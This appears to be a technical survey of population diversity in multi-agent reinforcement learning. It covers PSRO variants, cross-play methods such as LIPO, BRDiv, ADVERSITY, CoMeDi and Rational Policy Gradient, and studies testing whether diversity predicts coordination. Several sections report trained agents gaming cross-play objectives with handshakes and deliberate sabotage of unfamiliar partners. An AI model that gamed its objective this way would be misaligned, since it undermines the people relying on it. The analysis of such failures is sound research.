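The blunder shows why a larger hull isn't enough. Their proof covers both parts with a game in which one player has upgraded versions of rock, paper and scissors in addition to the ordinary ones. Each upgraded move gets the same results as its ordinary version, except that it beats that version instead of tying with it.

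Suppose this player's population contains ordinary scissors, upgraded rock and upgraded paper, and the opponents so far have played only rock, paper or an equal mixture of the two. By mixing these three policies, the player can guarantee an average payoff of at least 0.2 against any opponent. There are two candidates for the next policy:

- **Upgraded scissors** raises the guarantee to 0.33. But it differs from ordinary scissors only against scissors, which no opponent has played yet. Its payoff row is the same as that of ordinary scissors, so the hull doesn't grow.
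- **An equal mixture of ordinary and upgraded rock** enlarges the hull, because it does worse against rock than upgraded rock does. But upgraded rock is at least as good against every opponent, so the guarantee stays at 0.2.

Adding the useless candidate therefore enlarges the hull, while adding the useful one leaves it unchanged. The hull depends on which opponents the population has played, whereas exploitability depends on every opponent the game allows.

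### Policy space diversity

Yao and colleagues propose measuring distance between policies instead of payoffs. The *policy hull* $H$ is the set of all mixtures of existing policies. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains a new policy to earn a high reward and to be far from every mixture in this set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; u(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in H} \mathbb{E}_s\big[KL\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

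Here $\sigma$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture, and the states $s$ come from games that the new policy plays. Finding the nearest mixture exactly is hard, so in practice the method samples several mixtures and uses the smallest distance. This step took about 8% of the computing time in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck.

The method has two guarantees. First, a population whose policy hull contains another's is never more exploitable, because it can play every mixture that the other can. Second, training can stop growing the hull only when the population contains a Nash equilibrium of the full game. As long as population exploitability is above 0, at least one player has a best response outside the hull. This response earns more than any policy in the hull and has a positive distance from it, so the best solution to the training objective must also lie outside. The second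 guarantee assumes that each step finds the best solution, which reinforcement learning can't ensure.

The choice of weight $\lambda$ had a large effect on the results. In Leduc poker, over three runs, the final exploitability was:

| Diversity weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

A moderate weight on the diversity term reduced exploitability by about 40%, while the largest weight raised it above the level without the term. In a game with seven hills, exploitability fell from 0.409 without the term to 0.017 at the best weight and 0.082 at the largest. In the card game Goofspiel with eight cards, PSD-PSRO won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO and 64% against rectified PSRO.

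These results are good, but their guarantees are weaker than they may sound. Adding any policy to a population, including the blunder, can't raise its exploitability, because the old mixtures remain available. Yao and colleagues write that a strictly larger policy hull reduces exploitability, but they prove only that exploitability doesn't rise.

A policy outside the policy hull therefore need not be strategically useful. Suppose players can show rock with either hand, and the game counts these as separate actions. If a population has only right-handed rock, paper and scissors, a policy of always playing left-handed rock is infinitely far from every mixture by KL divergence. Adding it enlarges the policy hull, but the payoff hull correctly stays the same because left-handed rock earns the same payoffs as right-handed rock. The blunder is also infinitely far from every mixture, so only the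 reward term distinguishes it from a useful new move.

### Later versions of PSRO

Several later methods keep a varied population but rely less on a diversity bonus. In *Conflux-PSRO*, Huang, Lian and colleagues (2024) argue that such bonuses pull the best response away from winning and fill the population with weak policies. Their example is a maze in which a person has to reach a shelter before a monster catches them. Two of the person's known routes work well at first but lead to capture if followed to the end. The person can reach the shelter by starting on one route and switching to the other.

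An ordinary mixture can't do this, because it picks one policy for the whole game. Conflux-PSRO instead trains a controller that chooses among existing policies at every state, then compresses the result into a single new policy. It still uses KL divergence to select varied policies for the controller, but only from those with high equilibrium probabilities. Filtering by equilibrium probability first seems sensible, since a blunder would have a probability of 0 and never reach the diversity step. Huang and colleagues report lower exploitability than existing methods. *Fusion-PSRO* (2024) also builds new policies from old ones, and adding Yao and colleagues' diversity term improved its results further.

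Another reason to prefer distances between policies is that, unlike payoff-based metrics, they don't require a payoff matrix, which can take many games to update. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four players. When each player adds a tenth policy, updating the matrix takes about 3.4 million games, at 1,000 games per combination of policies, while training one best response takes around 10,000.

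One method keeps a limited number of policies and uses rough results from training to decide which to drop. It groups policies using Nash equilibria and removes the weakest member of the lowest group. Dropping the policy with the lowest average payoff instead would be risky, because a policy that loses to several weak opponents may be the only one that beats the strongest.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest change by selecting policies for their effect on population exploitability. Its method, Global PSRO, trains candidate responses to many mixtures of the existing policies. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added and keeps the one that gives the lowest estimate. It also adds the strongest opponent found during this estimation.

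The estimates contain errors, so a useless candidate could appear to help by chance. The method therefore penalizes candidates that the population's best mixture hardly uses, which directly guards against policies like the blunder.

They compared the methods on Goofspiel with 13 cards, giving each the same number of game steps and four runs. The table shows estimated population exploitability for four ways of weighting the existing policies when training a new one, with and without Yao and colleagues' diversity term:

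| Weighting of existing policies | Half budget, no diversity term | Half budget, diversity term | Full budget, no diversity term | Full budget, diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Equal weights | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

Halfway through, the diversity term had made the population more exploitable in all four cases. By the end it had helped in three, though some differences were within the variation between runs. Global PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.056 at half the budget and 0.046 at the end, well below all four cases. When Zhang and colleagues chose among the same candidates at random, performance dropped sharply, so much of the gain came from the selection. Using diversity to generate candidates still helped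 somewhat, mainly in Leduc poker.

Balduzzi and colleagues had already identified a limitation of selecting by exploitability. In a game where players can force a tie, a population that always does so has an exploitability of 0 but never takes advantage of a weak opponent. A designer who wants agents that can punish many kinds of mistakes needs variety that exploitability doesn't measure. Global PSRO also covers only two-player zero-sum games. With more players, or with partly shared interests, population exploitability is harder to compute, and Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of a replacement to future work.

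## Cross-play diversity in cooperative games

In cooperative games, researchers can compare agents by how well they work together. Suppose two friends who can't contact each other must each go to a café or a station. Both earn 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise:

| | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 1 | 0 |
| Station | 0 | 1 |

Two friends who want to meet can go to the café or the station, and either works as long as both choose the same one. Each solution is a *convention*, an arbitrary answer to a recurring coordination problem.

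### The cross-play matrix

Suppose four separate training runs each produce a pair of players. The pairs from runs 1 and 2 meet at the café, and those from runs 3 and 4 meet at the station. A tester then matches the first player from every run with the second player from every run:

| First player | Second player from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
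| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the *self-play* scores, for players trained together. All four are 1, so they give no information about diversity. The other entries are *cross-play* scores. A 0 means that two runs have incompatible conventions, and a 1 means that players from two runs could be swapped without losing reward.

Several training methods try to raise the diagonal and lower everything else. A simple version maximizes

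$$\sum_i J(\pi_i,\pi_i) - \alpha\sum_{i\neq j} J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

where $J(\pi_i,\pi_j)$ is the expected return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on cross-play. With two runs and $\alpha = 0.5$, two café pairs score 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, while a café pair and a station pair score 2. Without the self-play term, players who never met anyone would do as well as either.

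### Learning incompatible policies

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023) introduced a method of this kind, called LIPO, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*. They reason that similar policies are compatible, so incompatible policies can't be similar. In games with several possible goals, LIPO consistently found more solutions than the methods they compared it with. They also report that LIPO's populations produced more robust generalist agents in a version of Overcooked with several recipes.

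Sarkar and colleagues show the advantage over action distances in a game called Blind Bandits. Each of two players moves left or right three times without seeing the other's moves. They earn one reward if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, whatever their other moves. Sixteen of the 64 possible move sequences satisfy this rule. A second reward requires one exact sequence, which starts and ends with right.

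When an action-based diversity method trained two pairs of agents, both nearly always settled on the first reward, so the pairs were interchangeable even if their moves differed. With a penalty for cross-play, a second pair that copied the first pair's convention would gain nothing overall, because its cross-play score would cancel its self-play score. In ten runs with this penalty, the second pair consistently found the other reward.

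LIPO trains all its agents at the same time, which can make training unstable, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). Sarkar and colleagues instead train conventions one after another and keep the earlier ones fixed, so each new convention has a stationary target.

### Best-Response Diversity

Rahman and colleagues apply the same idea to a pool of training partners. In their game, teammates that take different routes to landmark A differ only superficially, and a learner trained with them never learns to go to landmark B.

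Their metric, Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), uses a matrix in which $C_{ij}$ is the return of teammate $i$ with the best response to teammate $j$. They add up the diagonal entries and the gaps between each diagonal entry and the others in its row and column. For $K$ teammates, this simplifies to

$$BRDiv = (2K-1)\sum_i C_{ii} - 2\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}$$

If reaching the same landmark earns 1, two teammates that both go to A score 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, no matter how different their routes are. If one goes to A and the other to B, the score is 6. These scores assume that each response goes to a fixed landmark. Training on BRDiv encourages that, because a response that followed its teammate would raise the off-diagonal scores.

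Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three games, with five runs of each method. They generated a pool of teammates, trained a learner on it, and paired the learner with unfamiliar partners. BRDiv gave the best overall results in a game where players try to reach the same corner of a grid and in a foraging game. In the foraging game, its teammates learned to collect three objects in different orders, which a good partner has to match.

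BRDiv did worse than the alternatives in a cooking game when the partners followed hand-written rules and could do only part of the job. The teammates it produced for training finished a dish in 17 to 20 steps, while those from some versions of TrajeDi, which rewards varied trajectories, needed 53 to 233. Learners that had practiced with these slow teammates were better prepared to finish the work alone, but BRDiv's preference for high self-play scores had removed this kind of variety.

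LIPO and BRDiv can also give a higher score to a pool that lacks some necessary conventions. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives an example in which teammates can head for any of four corners. A pool that covers all four has a LIPO score of $36 - 48\alpha$. A pool that covers only two corners, each twice, scores $40 - 40\alpha$, which is higher for any positive $\alpha$. The two-corner pool has higher self-play scores. It also has a lower cross-play total, despite its duplicates, because partial successes between different conventions add up in the four-corner pool.

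### Clustering agents by cross-play

A cross-play matrix can also show how many distinct groups a finished population contains. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define the similarity of two trained pairs $A$ and $B$ as

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 denote the first and second player in each pair. If the pairs earn 100 and 80 in self-play, and their two mixed teams earn 90 each, the similarity is 180/180 = 1. The pairs can exchange players without losing total reward, so for this purpose they are interchangeable. If the mixed teams earn 60 and 30, the similarity is 0.5.

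Ni and colleagues then used spectral clustering, which is meant to find groups with high similarity within each group and low similarity between groups. In an Overcooked kitchen called Large Room, they sorted ten pairs into three groups. They trained one best response for each group and a system that observes a new partner and selects the response that seems to fit.

This approach worked at least as well as a single best response to the whole population in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when agents could see only part of the kitchen. Removing the clustering step lowered the average score, which is good evidence that the groups capture differences relevant to a partner. The number of groups seems less important, since fixing it at anything from two to five gave similar results.

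The similarity score also loses some information. Two mixed teams that earn 90 and 0 get the same score as two that earn 45 each, although in the first case one team works well and the other fails completely. Compatibility doesn't always divide agents into clean groups, either. A player that adapts to its partner may work with both café-goers and station-goers, even though those two groups can't work with each other.

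### Handshakes and sabotage

Agents can lower their cross-play scores without learning a new way to do the task, by recognizing their usual partner and refusing to cooperate with anyone else. In the Overcooked plate handshake described by Sarkar and colleagues, a cook leaves a plate in an odd place and, if its partner doesn't pick it up, spoils the rest of the game, for example by doing nothing.

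The training objective rewards agents for using a handshake to recognize their usual partner and sabotaging anyone who fails it. Suppose a new pair cooks 5 meals in self-play and 5 with players from an earlier run. With a cross-play weight of 0.5, its score is 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the handshake reduces self-play to 4.8 meals but sabotage reduces cross-play to 0, the score rises to 4.8. The sabotage doesn't reduce self-play further because the usual partner always completes the handshake.

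Sarkar and colleagues also explain why such a pair is of little use. They rate a set of conventions by taking each possible new partner, finding the convention in the set that works best with that partner, and averaging the scores. Adding a convention $\pi$ improves this rating by at least

$$p(\pi)\Big[J(\pi,\pi) - \max_{\pi^*} J(\pi,\pi^*)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ ranges over the conventions already in the set and $p(\pi)$ is the probability that a new partner uses $\pi$. A handshake makes the part in brackets large. But hardly any real partner would insist on a misplaced plate, so $p(\pi)$ is close to 0. Cross-play training optimizes the bracket and ignores the probability.

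### Reinterpreting hidden information in Hanabi

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ADVERSITY, a method that trains a new agent to differ from a given one. The method relies on Hanabi's hidden cards and tries to prevent sabotage by making it impossible for an agent to know whether cooperation will be rewarded.

At each turn, ADVERSITY takes what the new agent has observed and draws a fresh set of hidden cards that fits those observations. It then imagines the next two moves in one of two ways:

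- **With the given agent:** it assumes that this agent's policy produced all the earlier moves, lets this agent reply, and counts any points as negative.
- **With the new agent's own kind:** it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent produced the earlier moves, lets a copy of the new agent reply, and counts points as positive.

The real game then continues unchanged. Since either case can follow any history, the agent can't wait for a failed handshake before starting to sabotage. The lowest version in the sequence treats earlier moves as random, which also discourages agents from building arbitrary codes.

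Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a simplified version of LIPO, which they call self-play worst response. It plays three quarters of its training games with itself and a quarter with the given agent, with rewards reversed. They trained three agents by each method against each of four existing Hanabi agents. They counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that it should have known was unplayable:

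| Existing agent | Cross-play score, worst response | Cross-play score, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, worst response | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Both methods averaged about 24 of 25 possible points in self-play. Worst response ranks as the better diversity method in every row when judged only by cross-play score, but its scores are low largely because its agents lose deliberately. The game ends with a score of 0 after three mistakes, and the worst-response agents made 2.67 on average. They also sabotaged games with agents they had never trained against.

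The agents that ADVERSITY trained to differ from Rank Bot did so in a way that a Hanabi player could describe. Rank Bot prefers hints about a card's number, while these agents consistently used color hints to mark playable cards. Agents from three separate runs averaged 24.09 points when paired with one another, so they had found the same alternative. The runs for Color Bot and OBL were less consistent, averaging 10.93 and 8.33.

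The method works only in games where players take turns and see each other's actions. It also requires a simulator that can restart from imagined hands, a model of which hands are likely, and a lot of computation. Sarkar and colleagues add that it wouldn't help in Overcooked, where players see the whole kitchen. If a plate is still on the counter, players have no hidden information to reinterpret as if the usual partner had picked it up.

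### Mixing self-play and cross-play

Sarkar and colleagues' own method, CoMeDi, makes such situations part of ordinary cooperation. It adds *mixed-play* games to training. For a random number of steps, each player's action comes at random from either the new convention or an earlier one. From then on, both players follow the new convention, and only this second part counts toward learning. The full objective for a new convention $\pi$ is

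$$J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha J(\pi,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is now the most compatible earlier convention, $J_M$ is the return from the second part of the mixed-play games, and $\beta$ is its weight. A cook who sees an untouched plate may be about to work with its usual partner, so sabotage now costs reward.

They tested this on a line of five positions. In each of two turns, both players must move one or two positions, and they earn a bonus for landing on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. A first convention, trained by ordinary self-play, worked best with partners that broke ties by moving right. The table describes the second convention:

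| Mixed-play weight | Self-play score | Cross-play score with first convention | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with a left-moving partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

The convention that sabotages again has the lowest cross-play score. At a weight of 0.5, the second convention reached the maximum self-play score and was the best complement to the first. At a weight of 1, it partly reverted to the first convention, and 24% of cross-play games between the two were perfect.

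CoMeDi assumes that agents lose some reward when they repeat a handshake. If they have a signal that doesn't reduce their reward, such as a light they can switch on without delaying their work, they can identify each other again at every step. Sarkar and colleagues suggest removing signals that the task doesn't need or reducing the reward of agents that use them.

### The CoMeDi user study

Sarkar and colleagues then tested whether people cooperate better with an agent trained on CoMeDi's conventions. They recruited 25 people online to play 40-second games of Overcooked with four AI partners in two kitchens. Each person played two games with each partner per kitchen, in random order. One partner had trained only in self-play. The other three had each learned from a pool of eight conventions, and the pools differed in how training had encouraged diversity:

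| AI partner | Average score, Coordination Ring | Average score, Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Pool with varied action probabilities | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Pool with low cross-play, no mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi pool | 3.68 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi did better than the other AI partners in both kitchens, by statistically significant margins. It also did better than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring. That comparison is less reliable because the expert played in person with a separate group of eight people.

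The last two rows differ only in mixed-play, so mixed-play clearly helped, though perhaps not by making the conventions more diverse. In Coordination Ring, the conventions in the CoMeDi pool earned between 4.92 and 5.99 in self-play, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 without mixed-play. The final agent therefore learned from more skilled examples. Mixed-play also exposed those examples to a wider range of situations.

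The conventions that people used provide better evidence for diversity. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match moments from these games to the eight CoMeDi conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. In Cramped Room, 16 mostly followed the fifth convention and eight the second. The search for incompatible conventions had found these two most common styles, which ordinary self-play had missed. Several other conventions matched almost nobody, and about half of all moments didn't clearly match any convention.

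### Requiring a best response to some partner

ADVERSITY and CoMeDi both make it harder to recognize a partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, argue that this isn't enough, because agents can sabotage cross-play without recognizing anyone. One of their examples is a game with a single decision, in which both players receive the payoff shown:

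| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The natural pair of conventions is (A, C) and (B, E). Each earns 1 in self-play, and both mixed teams earn 0. But suppose the second player in the first pair switches from C to D. With the cross-play weight of 0.25 that Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments, the objective changes as follows:

| Two conventions | Self-play scores | Cross-play scores | Objective |
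|---|---|---|---|
| (A, C) and (B, E) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 2 − 0.25 × 0 = 2 |
| (A, D) and (B, E) | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 1.9 − 0.25 × (−1) = 2.15 |

Training therefore favors D, although C gets a higher reward with either A or B as the partner's action. The players have only one observation and act only once, so a handshake is impossible. ADVERSITY has no hidden information to reinterpret. CoMeDi has no later steps in which to restore cooperation, so mixed-play could at most add more ordinary self-play. That would reduce D's advantage in training, but training would still favor D if the cross-play weight were large enough.

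To fix this, Lauffer and colleagues require every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D is never a best response, so the requirement excludes it and leaves (A, C) and (B, E).

Rational Policy Gradient tries to enforce this by giving each agent a private training partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns mainly by maximizing its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator predicts how its own behavior will affect the agent's learning, and uses this to steer the agent toward a policy that does well in self-play and badly in cross-play. The experimenters discard the manipulators after training.

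In one test, two players earned a reward for collecting coins of the same color. The method produced one agent that preferred red and another that preferred green. When paired, they began with different colors but responded to the mismatch by switching to a matching coin, so they still earned some reward, whereas CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to zero. When the experimenters added a square that penalized both players, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it for sabotage, while agents trained with manipulators avoided it.

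The results in Cramped Room were further apart:

| Method | Self-play reward | Cross-play reward |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Cross-play minimization | 240 | 1.25 |
| Cross-play minimization with manipulators | 240 | 240 |

Videos showed agents from the first two methods standing in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity.

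Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They took an agent trained by self-play in the same kitchen and used a manipulator to find a partner that exposed its weaknesses. With that partner, the agent's reward fell from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned a convention in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved counterclockwise. Either direction is reasonable, so Cramped Room does contain incompatible conventions, at least for inflexible agents. The cross-play reward of 240 shows that agents can learn to adapt to each other in this kitchen.

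Part of that flexibility may arise because Lauffer and colleagues also train the agents a little on cooperating with one another, to keep them from failing merely because a partner is unfamiliar. This training directly raises cross-play scores, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of requiring best responses.

In longer games, the requirement is also weaker than it looks, because a best response only has to do well in situations that arise with its partner. For example, if a partner always picks up the misplaced plate and refuses to work without it, the cook with the plate handshake is a best response to that partner, because the cook's sabotage is never triggered. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee that their method finds rational policies. The method also takes about three times as long as cross-play minimization without manipulators.

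### Weak agents and untested conditions

A low cross-play score can also result from incompetence. Cui and colleagues point out that some policies fail when play departs even slightly from training. Two such agents may score badly together even if they have learned the same convention.

Testing each agent with additional partners can help distinguish these cases. One ADVERSITY agent scored about 2 points with Rank Bot, but about 20 with each of Color Bot and OBL. It can cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so its failure with Rank Bot probably reflects a difference in conventions. The agent trained to differ from OBL scored less than 5 with each of the seven other agents in the comparison. It might have discovered an unusual convention, or it might be brittle, and we can't tell which from the scores.

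Agents with high cross-play scores may still behave differently under conditions that the tester didn't try. Suppose two cooks deliver five meals in every pairing, but if a partner freezes, one finishes the soup alone and the other waits indefinitely. The cross-play matrix doesn't reveal this difference because none of the tested partners ever freezes.

In Sarkar and colleagues' user study, some CoMeDi agents in Cramped Room picked up an onion and relied on the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood still instead of putting down the onion and getting the plate itself, since none of its training conventions had included that situation. A tester could look for such differences between agents by adding slow, unreliable and frozen partners to the cross-play matrix.

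## Whether higher diversity scores predict better outcomes

Some researchers have measured a population's diversity and then tested the population on an outcome the metric doesn't measure, such as how well a learner trained with that population cooperates with new partners. More diverse populations did better in some experiments, no better in others, and worst in one. In most of these studies, something else changed along with the diversity score, so it is hard to tell whether diversity affected the outcome.

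### Larger populations in four games

McKee and colleagues found that expected action variation, their measure of how much agents' actions differ, rose with population size in all four of their games. They then tested whether agents from larger populations also performed better in mixed groups. In HarvestPatch, one agent from the population under test joined five from another population. In Capture the Flag, two agents from one population played against two from another. The agents played on the same single map they had trained on, so only the agents from the other population were new to them.

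| Game | Action variation with 8 agents | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | None detected |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | None detected |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | Higher reward |
| Capture the Flag | 0.44 | Higher skill rating |

HarvestPatch had more action variation than Capture the Flag, but only the Capture the Flag players improved. HarvestPatch players gather apples that regrow, and an individual always does better in the short term by harvesting greedily. This may explain the difference, because an agent learns little from practicing with varied players if its best response is much the same whatever they do.

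In Capture the Flag, the skill rating improved most when the population grew from one agent to two, rising from 751 to 936. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means winning about 74% of games. Going from eight agents to 16 added only 22 points, which means winning about 53% of games. Much of the benefit of a larger population may therefore come from having any other agent to train with.

McKee and colleagues changed the population size, which changed diversity. A larger population also differs in other ways. For example, an agent meets each partner less often. A cleaner test would compare populations of the same size with different amounts of variation. They built such populations for HarvestPatch by giving four agents either the same motive or different ones, but used them to check the metric. They cite earlier work in which different motives helped groups in this game, so the kind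 of variation may matter more than the amount.

### The most diverse Overcooked population

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, collect workshop papers on how agents model one another. One of these papers, by Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, compares five populations of Overcooked partners in six kitchens. Four came from existing methods:

- **FCP** (fictitious co-play) trains agents from different random seeds and saves each at three stages of training.
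- **MEP** rewards population entropy.
- **TrajeDi** rewards differences between trajectories.
- **HSP** gives each agent random rewards for subtasks, such as picking up onions.

The fifth population came from a quality-diversity search related to MAP-Elites. Its archive had 1,000 cells, defined by how many onions and dishes the agents picked up and how many ingredients they put in the pot.

The experimenters trained a generalist agent with each population, using three random seeds, and paired it with unfamiliar partners. They measured diversity in three ways. Skill variance is the variance of the teams' average returns. Event dispersion is the spread of the teams' subtask counts. Joint dispersion includes both the counts and the returns.

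| Population | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Joint dispersion | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 0.24 |

The population with the highest event and joint dispersion produced the worst generalist. The rank correlation with the generalist's score was 0.3 for skill variance and −0.4 for both kinds of dispersion, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that diversity is not a good indicator of how well the generalist will coordinate.

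The negative correlations depend on a single population, the one produced by the quality-diversity search. Without it, both dispersion scores have a correlation of +0.2. That population was also unusual because the search started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, and the resulting teams varied little in skill. The search deliberately varied some of the subtask counts used to compute event dispersion, so the population's high score on that metric is unsurprising. These counts can change without affecting what a partner needs to do, such as when a cook picks up more onions.

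The test may also have favored HSP, because the unfamiliar partners came from ZSC-Eval, a benchmark that trains partners much as HSP does, with random rewards for subtasks. HSP's generalist had therefore already practiced with similar agents.

Hedayatian and colleagues found a better predictor: the return a generalist loses when its partner is replaced halfway through an episode with another from its training population. A generalist that has adapted to its partner should lose return after the swap. The average loss was 32.8 with HSP partners. With partners from the quality-diversity search, the return rose by 8.6, which suggests that the generalist behaved the same way with all of them. The rank correlation between this loss and the score with new partners was 0.7.

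This measure is closer to a swap test than the dispersion scores are, because it depends on whether differences between partners matter to the agent working with them. But five populations in random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. A large loss could also mean that the generalist is slow to adjust to a change. The measure requires a trained generalist, so a designer can't use it to choose a population before training the generalist.

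### Choosing test partners by their best responses

The choice of test partners can change which training population looks best. ZSC-Eval (Wang et al., 2024) trains many candidate partners and keeps a subset that is as diverse as possible, measured by the best responses to them rather than by their own behavior.

Suppose a test set contains nine onion carriers, who each take a different route, and one cook who stays at the stove. A learner that scores 0.9 with every carrier and 0.1 with the stove cook averages 0.82. All nine carriers have the same best response, which is to wait at the stove, so selecting by best response would keep only one carrier and the stove cook. The learner's average would then be 0.5, which better reflects that it can handle only one of the two situations.

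This method still needs a way to compare the best responses. Two agents trained separately as best responses to the same carrier might move around the stove differently, and a distance based on their actions would count them as distinct. To check whether two partners require different responses, a tester can swap their best responses. If each does as well with the other's partner, one of the two partners is redundant.

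A test set chosen this way also gives rare styles as much weight as common ones. In Sarkar and colleagues' user study, 20 of 25 people mostly followed the same convention in one kitchen. An agent's performance with a varied test set indicates how many kinds of partner it can handle, which may differ from how well it does with a typical person.

### Low action diversity and good results with people

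*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* tests AI partners with people. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains both the partner pool and the final agent in many automatically generated kitchens. The experimenters assigned each of 73 participants to one of two kitchens, where they played a short game with each of six AI agents. CECP's agent earned a significantly higher average return than every other agent in both kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

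CECP's partner pool had the lowest action diversity in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, its Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.245, compared with 0.384 to 0.456 for FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. In Counter Circuit, it was 0.334, compared with 0.366 to 0.493. CoMeDi, which trains partners to have incompatible conventions, had the highest divergence in both.

This doesn't mean that low diversity helped, because CECP's agent had other advantages. It had practiced in many kitchens, though not the two test kitchens, while the FCP, MEP and CoMeDi agents had each trained in only one. It had also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, and removing this component made separately trained agents coordinate less well. These advantages apparently outweighed the lower action diversity among its partners. The divergence may also miss differences in skill, since it describes eight agents per method,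 whereas CECP's learner trained with six agents at three stages of training.

Partner variety still seems to have helped CECP. In a foraging game with new partners and new goal locations, its agent earned about twice as much as one that had trained only with itself across varied locations. That gain also includes any benefit from CECP's prediction component.

### Specialists and overfit partners

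*Diversity Is Not All You Need* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul) argues that training partners should be specialized as well as diverse. Suppose one pool contains three cooks who can each do every job, and another contains one who carries onions, one who plates the soup and one who serves it. Both pools cover all the jobs, but a learner paired with an all-rounder can leave the job it finds hardest to its partner. A learner paired with a specialist has to do whatever the specialist doesn't.

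Charakorn and colleagues use mutual information to measure the diversity and specialization of training partners. Partners trained to do badly in cross-play are diverse and specialized, but they are also overfit, which makes them less useful for training other agents. The researchers therefore train new partners that keep the specialized behaviors without the overfitting, and generalists trained with these partners are more robust. Because the new partners take their behaviors from the old ones, the improvement probably comes from reduced overfitting rather than added diversity.

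### Partners written from descriptions

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) show that pools that rely on random seeds for diversity can miss conventions. In one of their games, two agents earn a reward only if they meet at one of four landmarks. They trained five pools of four agents by self-play, with a different seed for each agent. The pools covered an average of 2.8 landmarks. Only one pool covered all four, and in another all four agents chose the western landmark.

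Chance is enough to explain the average that they describe as a collapse to a few conventions, because four agents that chose landmarks independently and at random would cover 2.7 on average. A designer who relies on seeds to find conventions needs more seeds than there are conventions.

PopGen instead starts with a language model, which writes many descriptions of ways to play and selects the best ones. The model then writes a program to carry out each description. A second model checks recordings of the game, and if it judges that a program doesn't behave as described, the first model revises the program. The diversity score is the average distance between numerical representations of the descriptions.

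Nonsense descriptions could also be far apart, so the selection favors realistic, relevant and specific ones. On sets of 30 descriptions, PopGen scored 0.73 for diversity and 12.7 out of 15 for quality. When the model wrote each description without seeing the others, diversity was 0.45 and quality was 14.5.

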